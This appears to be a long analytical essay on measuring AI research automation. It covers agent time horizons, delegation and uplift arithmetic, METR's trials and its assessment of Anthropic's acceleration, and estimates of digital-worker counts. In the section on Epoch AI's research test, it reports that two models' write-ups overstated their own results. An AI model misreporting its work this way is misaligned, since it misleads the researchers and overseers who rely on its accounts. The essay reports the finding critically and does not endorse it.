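"Without human help" is also a strict standard. According to OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the first half of 2026 involved at least one human intervention, so the success rate with help allowed was more than twice the rate without it. The rate without help is the right one for judging whether an agent could replace someone, but the rate with help is more relevant to uplift, as long as the time people spend helping is subtracted from the gain.

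This distinction also affects how to read OpenAI's announcement, in the same September report, that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents completed about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. That result is compatible with the announcement, but such an intern would still need help with most tasks that take people a day.

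### How delegation changes the success rate

METR chooses the tasks in its tests, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, so the success rate can change even if the agents don't improve. OpenAI acknowledges this, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) mentions it as a possible reason the success rate rose.

Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of work, monitoring and serving code, and m is the share that is monitoring. With OpenAI's success rates for the two, the overall rate is

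success = 0.79m + 0.25(1 − m)

If monitoring grows from 30% of delegated tasks to 60%, the overall success rate rises from 41% to 57% even though the agents are the same. OpenAI reported in September that monitoring was among the uses that had grown most since January, so a shift like this may have happened.

Researchers may also give better agents harder tasks, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement. OpenAI also saw higher-level and longer tasks become more common. The published rates don't show which effect was larger. OpenAI could find out by running old and new models on the same sample of past requests.

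The 46% success rate in October also depends on which tasks researchers chose to delegate. If they keep for themselves the tasks they expect agents to fail, the rate for all two-to-four-hour research tasks would be lower. High-level planning made up a minimal share of agents' output in September, so the figures hardly cover it.

### Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

Naam uses the companies' data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam finds that, at 80% success, benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, gives ratios of 111 and 114.

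Naam estimates the benchmark horizons in this comparison by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the time horizon that METR would be expected to find. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps use estimates for the models behind the internal data. A second comparison uses the best model available on 1 September, which has an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, and gives ratios of 133 and 177. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

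OpenAI's published success rates support Naam's figure for the company. If the two October rates are placed at the logarithmic midpoints of their bands (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the slope is 0.46 per doubling. That is not far from METR's average of 0.6, so human time predicts difficulty reasonably well for this work. The resulting curve has a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12 minutes.

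For Google, Naam relies on the company's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, and that people remain involved even though AI is automating some parts of it. Both findings fit a short internal horizon, but neither confirms the 9-minute figure, because research could fail to speed up for reasons other than the length of tasks agents can do.

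### How much of the gap is real

The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of 80% as the success threshold. Both of OpenAI's October rates are well below 80%, so the 16-minute horizon comes from extending the curve to much shorter tasks. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly change.

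Tasks that no agent could complete also shorten the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. A researcher might request an analysis of data that turns out to be missing, or give up on the idea before the agent finishes. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. With METR's average slope, this would make the 80% horizon a fifth as long, but the 50% horizon only a third shorter. If 20% of tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon.

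People get impossible requests at work, so failures on such requests matter to a manager who wants to know how often delegated work succeeds. They matter much less in a comparison with METR's tasks, since METR tries to remove tasks that nobody could complete.

The two sets of hours may also measure different people's work. METR times newcomers to the code, while OpenAI may be estimating times for its own researchers, who already know the code and would finish the same task faster. On the four issues from METR's own code repository, newcomers took an average of 80 minutes longer than maintainers. Adding 80 minutes to OpenAI's 12-minute horizon makes it about an hour and a half, which reduces the 33-fold gap to about fourfold. Four issues are a weak basis for a correction, but they show that differences in whose time is counted could account for much of the gap.

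The estimated benchmark horizons are another problem. At METR's average slope, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would mean a 50% horizon of about 130 hours, but the best public models that Kinniment and colleagues tested in November reached 27 hours. Much of the 133-fold gap therefore comes from an estimate far above METR's own measurements. The table shows how the result for OpenAI depends on the comparison used.

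| Comparison | Benchmark horizon | Internal horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam, best model on 1 September, 80% success | 26.7 hours | 12 minutes | 133 |
| Naam, matched models, 80% success | about 6.6 hours | 12 minutes | 33 |
| METR's November result and OpenAI's October rates, 50% success | 27 hours | 2.2 hours | 12 |
| Matched models, 80% success, with 80 minutes added for newcomers | about 6.6 hours | 1.5 hours | 4 |

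The third row still compares different models, because METR tested the best public ones and OpenAI's researchers used OpenAI's. The 6.6 hours in the second and fourth rows is based on the assumption that Naam used the same internal horizon in both comparisons.

Every version leaves a gap, and OpenAI agrees. According to Newsroom America, the company reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to verify. Naam is right that nobody should read a 27-hour horizon as a guarantee of how well a model will do office work. But dividing METR's figure by 33 would be a poor correction, because the right divisor could be several times larger or smaller. A company that has logged its own agents' work would do better to count how often the agents succeed at tasks of each length.

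Anthropic has published less of this kind of data than OpenAI, so the gap might be different there. Naam discusses the objection that Anthropic is far ahead, and criticizes the company for releasing too little data to test it.

### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. Based on the March and October rates, the 80% horizon also grew slowly, from 13 minutes to only 16. The 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than the original seven months.

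The two results differ because agents improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the success curve and slowed the growth of the 80% horizon. That slow growth is therefore weak evidence that AI is improving slowly at real work.

Comparing the odds of success on tasks of fixed length avoids this problem. These odds can also be compared with results from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which collected 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as game development, architecture, data analysis and video. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. People then judged whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

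In October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports success rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Work | Change | Period | Odds of success multiply each year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's checkable tasks | horizon doubles every 3.6 months | latest trend | 7 |
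| OpenAI, 2 to 4 hours | 23% to 46% | 7 months | 6 |
| OpenAI, 4 to 8 hours | 13% to 35% | 7 months | 9 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 41.3% | 13 months | 21 |

The first row assumes METR's earlier average slope of 0.6, and changes in delegation may have affected the OpenAI rows. Even so, AI has been improving at these two kinds of paid work at least about as fast as on METR's tests. If Opus 5.5's 21% is used instead of Fable 5.2's result, the odds on the Remote Labor Index still rise about ninefold a year. AI improved far more slowly at the office tasks that workers rated for the MIT study, where the odds rose about 1.5-fold a year, but that study ended with models from August 2025.

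The freelance results give another estimate of the gap in level. On METR's average slope, an AI with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at about two-thirds of 11.5-hour tasks. Fable 5.2 succeeded at 41%, which corresponds to a horizon of seven or eight hours. That would be a three- to fourfold gap, on projects that often involve images, video or design and that no program can score.

These projects are still more clearly defined than many jobs. Each one comes with a brief and the files the freelancer used, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that required talking to the client. An AI that can satisfy a client who provides a finished brief may still be bad at finding out what a client wants when there is no brief.

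### Research without a clear right answer

The largest remaining gap is in research where someone has to decide what is worth doing. Speeding up a program has an obvious measure of success, but a researcher with an open question has to choose one. On an open-ended research task in June, METR saw Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize.

METR's November update included two tests of judgment. In one, on designing AI evaluations, METR's staff found no model's work useful, but Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

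A change from one verbal grade to another over a year shows progress, but it isn't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Experts have to read and grade each result, which limits the number of results, and they may disagree about what should pass. Measuring the tasks in human time doesn't solve this problem, because two people could each spend a week designing an evaluation and only one of them produce an evaluation that METR would use.

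METR already relies on other evidence when it assesses the strongest models. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) gave the model an open-ended research task, a test of conceptual reasoning and a contest to train a small language model quickly. But it based its conclusions mainly on what it knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

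Epoch AI tested a larger piece of research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and gave them a budget of thousands of dollars for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, so anyone relying on them would have overestimated what the models could do.

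Two newer models did better but did not fully match the human method, even though it was already in their training data. That exposure makes their results hard to compare with the earlier ones. Any test that asks AI to rediscover something has this problem, because the answer soon enters the training data of new models. Repeating the test fairly would require another good method that nobody has published yet.

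*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions so that they couldn't rely on published answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two projects are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they show why adding up hours can mislead. If engineering takes five weeks of a six-week project, an agent that does the engineering but reaches the wrong conclusions has not produced five-sixths of a paper, and may have produced nothing usable.

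This gap also shows signs of narrowing. The Rundown AI reports that the OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report still criticized agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas.

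## Converting task length into time saved and faster research

An AI with a 4-hour time horizon saves its user less than 4 hours on a 4-hour task, because it fails about half the time and someone has to tell it what to do and check the result.

### Delegating a four-hour task

Suppose an employee gives the AI a task that would take 4 hours by hand. The employee spends an hour writing instructions and checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the AI has failed. On average the employee spends

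1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 hours

Delegation therefore saves one hour in four, or 25%. More generally, if a task takes T hours by hand, the AI succeeds with probability p, and instructions and checking take c hours, the employee spends

c + (1 − p)T

Delegation saves time only if c, the time spent on instructions and checking, is less than pT, the agent's success rate multiplied by the time a person would need for the task. In the example, the saving disappears once instructions and checking take two hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. At that rate, delegating a three-hour task saves time only if instructions and checking take less than 83 minutes.

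The formula assumes that the employee notices every failure. If the employee misses a share d of the failures, and each missed failure later costs L hours to find and repair, the average becomes

c + (1 − p)((1 − d)T + dL)

The table shows the saving on the 4-hour task at 50% success. The last column assumes that the employee misses one failure in five and that each missed failure adds 12 hours.

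| Instructions and checking | Saving if the employee catches every failure | Saving if one failure in five gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 38% | 18% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 5% |
| 2 hours | none | 20% loss |

Checking less carefully can therefore take more time overall. An employee who cuts the hour of checking to 30 minutes, and as a result misses one failure in five, spends 3.3 hours on average instead of 3.

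The saving can also be larger than 25%. If half the work in a failed attempt is usable, the average time per task falls to 2 hours. If the employee can tell beforehand which tasks the AI will fail, and delegates only the others, it falls to 2.5 hours. People who use an AI every day probably get better at predicting which tasks it will fail.

Asking the AI to try again after a failure helps less than the 50% success rate suggests. GPT-5's results varied between attempts on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If each attempt at those tasks has a 50% chance of success, a second attempt after a failure succeeds one time in six. On a 4-hour task, that saves an average of 40 minutes, so a retry saves time overall only if it takes less than that of the employee's time.

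The 4 hours is also how long the task takes someone new to the project. An employee who knows the project might need 80 minutes less, as METR's maintainers did on average. The task would then take 2 hours 40 minutes by hand, and delegating it would save only 20 minutes.

A time horizon alone doesn't determine c. In the January note for METR, Kwa writes that to get from horizons to research speed, researchers would have to measure how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves, for tasks of each length. Kwa suggests getting this data from screen recordings or code editor logs.

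### Doubling the horizon

Suppose the AI's horizon doubles from 4 hours to 8. With METR's average slope of 0.6, its success rate on 4-hour tasks rises from 50% to 65%. If instructions and checking still take an hour, the time saved on these tasks rises from 25% to 40%. Two further doublings raise it to 52% and then 61%. It cannot exceed 75%, because the hour of instructions and checking remains even if the AI never fails.

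Kwa gives another reason that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if the AI needs help half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complex and take a person longer to fix. If each takes twice as long, people will spend as much time fixing failures as before.

A longer horizon also makes it worthwhile to delegate longer tasks, which the calculation for a 4-hour task leaves out. Suppose instructions and checking always take a quarter of a task's length. Delegation then saves time on average if the AI succeeds more than 25% of the time. At METR's average slope, that holds for tasks up to 3.6 times the AI's horizon, so doubling the horizon from 4 hours to 8 raises the limit from about 14 hours to 28. Delegation then starts to save time in a job made up of 20-hour tasks, but the higher limit makes no difference in a job made up of two-hour tasks,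 which were already worth delegating.

### The bottleneck formula

Most jobs include work that AI doesn't speed up. Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole job. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If 60% of the work becomes ten times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2 times faster. Even if that 60% took no time, the whole job would be only 2.5 times faster. If that 60% instead took 25% less time, as in the delegation example, the whole job would be 1.18 times faster.

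After the tenfold speedup, the untouched work takes up 87% of the remaining time. Similarly, OpenAI expects that the tasks in its own research that are hardest to automate will take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It adds that computing power may also become more of a limit.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. A researcher who can get code with very little effort may instead run ten quick analyses where they once had time for only one carefully planned analysis. The gain is larger than the formula predicts if the extra analyses replace some of the planning, and smaller if they only produce more results for someone to read.

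### What METR's trials measured

Researchers can avoid much of this arithmetic by measuring uplift directly. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 issues from projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue, then compared how long the issues took with and without it.

The developers took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. At those rates, an issue that would have taken an hour without AI took them about 72 minutes, and they thought they had saved 12 minutes. Kwa (2026) attributes part of this misjudgment to inexperience with AI tools.

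The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI, since its models date from early 2025. It remains good evidence against relying on people's own estimates of time saved. It also shows that counting code can mislead, because developers can add more code while working more slowly. Among the ten developers who had issues both with and without AI allowed, the issues with AI allowed led to between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines (a 95% interval).

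METR then repeated the trial with newer models. METR's *Progress Report* (February 2026) finds that these models do speed developers up, but that the method has become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain issues, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk working without it. The true speedup was therefore probably larger than the raw data show.

Suppose a developer has 100 equally long issues. AI would halve the time for 50 of them and make no difference to the other 50, so it would save 25% of the total time. If the developer keeps 30 of the issues that AI would speed up out of the trial, the measured saving drops to 14%.

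Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which complicates the timing. Someone who works on three two-hour issues together and finishes them in three hours has done six hours' worth of work in half the time. But each issue was open for three hours, so timing them separately would show a 50% slowdown.

The old result that AI slows developers down therefore can't be assumed to hold for current models, and METR has no equally clean trial to replace it. Surveys are easier to run, but they again rely on self-reports, which are a problem. Participants in one METR survey reported an average uplift of about 2, according to Kwa.

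### Hours saved on tasks nobody would have done

METR has also tried to estimate uplift from coding agent transcripts. In a February 2026 study described in METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng analyzed 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This approach needs no control group, so nobody has to give up AI for half their work. In the study's title, Deng calls the result an upper bound on the productivity gain.

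One reason to treat such estimates as upper bounds is that people use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. Kwa gives examples from METR, including diagramming all the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Tom Cunningham of METR calls these "Cadillac tasks".

Suppose a tool would take 20 hours to build by hand but takes one hour with an agent, and is worth two hours of the person's ordinary work. Without the agent, the person would not have built it, so the real gain is the two hours it is worth minus the one hour spent, or one hour. Subtracting the build times gives 19 hours saved, which is 19 times the real gain.

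Such work still has some value. Someone who chooses to spend an hour on the tool presumably expects it to be worth at least an hour of other work. Kwa uses this to set a minimum value. Most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speedup on such tasks, so each hour the task would have taken by hand is worth at least 4% of an hour of core work. This holds only if people choose their tasks sensibly, and Kwa doubts that they always do, since writing code with AI can be more fun than other work.

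An analyst with access to the users could ask them, for each transcript, whether they would have done the task without AI, and count the hours saved separately. For tasks they would have skipped, the analyst would do better to ask how many hours of their normal work they would give up to have the result.

### Anthropic's code and OpenAI's experiments

AI companies publish several measures of how much AI contributes to their research. The largest numbers are for code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code per engineer per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which draws on the company's securities filing, reports a third-quarter figure more than 45 times the 2024 level.

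The two figures have different baselines, since the eightfold rise is relative to 2021–2024. Even so, a jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter probably doesn't reflect an equal jump in useful work. Between the first and second quarters, code per person had grown only from 5.8 to 8 times the 2021–2024 level. Engineers may have started using agents for much more low-value code, or stopped reading and trimming what the agents write.

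In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The share of work AI does isn't the same as the speedup it produces. If Claude did 26% of the work without taking any human time, and everything else took as long as before, the work overall would be only 1.35 times faster, by Amdahl's law. To double the overall speed, AI would also have to make the other 74% about 1.5 times faster. That is possible, because Claude can help with work that a person leads, but the 26% figure doesn't include such help.

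OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, so this ratio measures how long agents run, not how much human work they replace. An agent that spends eight hours watching a training run counts the same as one that spends eight hours fixing the code for it.

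OpenAI also found that each researcher who ran experiments was running more than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Use of its coding agent rose over the same period, but so did the available computing power, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. The count also doesn't measure whether the experiments were worth running. If researchers used to discard nine weak ideas before testing the tenth and now test all ten, experiments rise tenfold but discoveries may not rise.

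At OpenAI, researchers posted less in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and the company found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. One team stopped holding its troubleshooting sessions and now works on other improvements. The gain is small and hard to measure in hours, but it is better evidence of substitution than running time is, because people stopped doing something they used to do.

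By August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Udinmwen reports that some now use up to $23,000 a day. We can't tell from the hours saved whether spending the same money on more computing power for experiments would have sped up research more.

### From eight times the code to twice the speed

Kwa has tried to work out what the eightfold rise in code implies for research. The calculation depends on how much of a researcher's time went to coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be half. It uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which output depends on the amounts of code and of other work:

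U = M^β

M is the factor by which code output has risen, β is the share of time the researcher used to spend coding, and U is the resulting uplift, the factor by which the researcher's total useful output rises. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Amdahl's law gives a lower result for the same numbers. If half the work becomes eight times faster, the whole becomes 1.8 times faster. Kwa's formula gives a higher result because it lets additional code partly replace other work. Kwa argues that the eightfold rise rules out a strict bottleneck. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers who spent all their time on the other work could at most double their number of projects, so they would have no use for more than twice the code.

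This argument works only if the new code is as useful as the old. If most of the extra lines are padding or serve Cadillac tasks, useful code might have only doubled, and the strict bottleneck would still hold.

Kwa also found that, for an eightfold rise in code output, the result hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers move their time to other work, so they must code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much in the time left. If it is a very good replacement, they spend nearly all their time coding and need to be only about four times as fast. The uplift is 2.75 in one case and 3.07 in the other, because the two effects nearly cancel.

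They stop canceling when code output rises much further. In the economists' version of the formula, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one kind of work replaces another. When code output rises eightfold, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 moves the uplift only from 2.75 to 2.91. When output rises 45-fold, the same change moves the uplift from 3.7 to 12.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, the 45-fold rise would also require engineers to code 550 times as fast as before, which is hard to believe. The 45-fold figure is therefore much less informative about research than the older eightfold one.

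Lower-quality code would reduce the estimate. Kwa's rough central value from METR's 2025 trial is that AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, which would shrink the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, Kwa gets an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the assumptions behind it.

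Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure in a March 2026 survey, with a median estimate that AI had raised their output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The post describes a benefit that large as very unlikely.

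METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found an earlier staff survey on model use to be weak evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing and partly because it is hard to get accurate answers to such surveys. The March survey also relies on self-reports. In the 2025 trial, developers' beliefs about AI's effect on their speed were too favorable by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their reported fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold, close to Kwa's estimate. That agreement could easily be luck, since nobody has measured how far Anthropic's staff misjudge their gain.

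Faster researchers do not speed up AI research by the same factor, because they also need computing power for experiments. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

research speed = (labor uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times faster, and doubling the speed requires an uplift of about 3.5. This explains how Anthropic could say in April that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the company's pace of progress while Kwa estimated that Anthropic's researchers were more than twice as productive.

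Together, the two formulas raise code output to the power of 0.275 (0.5 times 0.55), so doubling the amount of code per engineer speeds up research by only 21%. The exponents are guesses, which makes the exact figure unreliable, but with any plausible values, a large rise in code output would produce a much smaller rise in research speed.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has since estimated the last quantity in this chain more directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would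 not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data is analyzed. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

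"Twice as fast" here means twice as many index points per year. Lewis's objection that such scales only rank models also applies. The objection would matter less if METR's other evidence supported the same figure, but outsiders can't check whether it does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

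In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant despite these limits, and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The finding is better evidence about research speed than any count of code, but readers have to trust METR for much of it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems twice as quickly, but omits the restriction to well-specified tasks.

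METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its old rate without AI. AI therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been. This is close to the 1.77 from Kwa's calculation, though both figures depend heavily on judgment. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to it in late 2025.

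In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) uses the result to test how much bottlenecks matter. A doubling of speed, mostly from more research labor, counts against some economists' expectation that progress will barely speed up if researchers become more productive while growth in computing power stays the same. Davidson thinks computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and that some of the recent speedup happened because progress became easier, for example through reinforcement learning. The test also depends on the 80% guess, because if AI caused only a small part of the acceleration, the doubling is weak evidence of what more labor can do.

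Small differences in these estimates can matter a lot when a company has set a threshold at a particular speedup. In a public document in August, Anthropic said the speedup from AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so the data can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

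### Why the figures differ so much

The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI range from 26% to 45-fold because they measure different things.

| Measure | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer at Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | more than 45 times the 2024 level | whether the code is useful, and all work other than coding |
| Agent running time at OpenAI, August 2026 | 3.1 times human working time | what the agents achieve |
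| Output as Anthropic's staff see it, March 2026 | 4 times | errors in people's own estimates |
| Uplift of Anthropic's researchers, estimated by Kwa | about 2.5 times | AI's help with work other than coding, and limits on computing power |
| Work that Claude leads at Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | AI's help with work that people lead |
| Speed of Anthropic's progress, estimated by METR | about 2 times | work without a clear specification |

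Output per person is the easiest to inflate, because people produce more of whatever AI makes almost effortless. A share of work can't exceed 100%, so it can look small while research is speeding up a lot. If people spend all their time on the part AI can't do, going from 90% to 95% automated halves that part and could double the speed, though the share rises by only five percentage points. Speed of progress matters most for forecasts, but it also depends on computing power and luck with new methods, not only on labor.

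*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking several measures together, because no single one shows how far AI has automated research. One proposed measure is how researchers divide their time, which would also help settle Kwa's calculation. If Anthropic's researchers now spend much less of their time coding than before AI, other work is a bottleneck, and if they spend more, code that AI has made easier to produce is replacing other work. OpenAI included researchers' time among the measures in its November report, alongside code, experiments and its own capability index. Comparing companies would require the same breakdown from Anthropic, both for now and for the years before AI.

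## Counting AI systems as workers or person-years

Some claims describe AI's contribution as a number of employees instead of a gain in speed. *Counting AGIs* quotes the best-known example, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei says that by about 2027, the computers that trained a model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

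To make such a count, researchers divide the available computing capacity by the capacity that one agent needs, then adjust for how fast the agents work and for how many hours:

workers = (total capacity / capacity per agent) × speed × (agent's hours / person's hours)

Suppose a data center can run 10,000 agents at once. If each works three times as fast as a person and runs for all 168 hours of the week while a person works 40, the data center "equals" 10,000 × 3 × 4.2, or 126,000 workers. This formula doesn't account for whether the agents do the work correctly.

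### Seven million digital workers

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, more than three times the workforce of the world's largest employer. The 90% interval was 400,000 to about 300 million.

Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens (the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes) OpenAI's models produced each day. For running models, OpenAI had computing power equal to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, enough for around 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI also estimated the total from usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, which comes to 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens per message. Adding a quarter for customers who connect their own software to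 the models gives 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

The count then depends on how many tokens equal one person's working day, which is much harder to say.

| What counts as a person's day | Digital workers |
|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens, from thinking at 380 words a minute for 8 hours | 80 million |
| 800,000 tokens, if GPT-5 needs 100,000 for an hour-long METR task | 24 million |
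| 8 million tokens, if GPT-5 needs 1 million for an hour-long METR task | 2.4 million |
| The computing power of a brain, at 10^15 operations a second | 100,000 |

All four rows use the same hardware, but the highest count is 800 times the lowest. The rows based on METR's tasks are the easiest to defend because they use what GPT-5 needed to finish a task, whereas the first row assumes that a token of GPT-5's output is worth as much as a token of human thought. But the METR-based rows apply only to software tasks that GPT-5 could do. Epoch AI combines the first three rows to get its figure of 7 million, and warns that this doesn't mean OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million people.

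*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) coincidentally arrives at almost the same number, 6.8 million, but for the whole world. It assumes that a digital employee produces 100 tokens a second, or 2.9 million in an eight-hour day, which is 12 times what Epoch AI's thinking-speed method assigns to a person. At that rate, Epoch AI's 19 trillion tokens equal 6.6 million workers at OpenAI alone, leaving almost none of the worldwide total for everyone else. Crediting the agents for producing text faster than people raises the worldwide count to between 68 and 680 million, even though agents that operate a computer through its menus and windows work no faster than people.

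### Growth in capacity

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips, which run agents more efficiently, explain most of the difference. Anyone who updated a worker count using only the growth in computing capacity would have ended that year with a number 43% too low.

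The opposite error is also possible. If new models use 4.6 times as much computing power per task as the old ones, the extra capacity doesn't increase the number of tasks completed or the number of agents, though the agents may be better.

Agents also need fast memory to keep track of long tasks, so some forecasts count memory instead of processing power. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 forecast that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. Switching to a smaller model can therefore multiply the count more than tenfold without adding any chips. But the count then refers to weaker workers, and even a billion of them may be unable to do a job that requires the best model.

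### 880,000 agent-hours on Navier–Stokes

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a $1 million prize. It proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. That converts easily into human units:

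10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours

880,000 / 2,000 = 440 person-years

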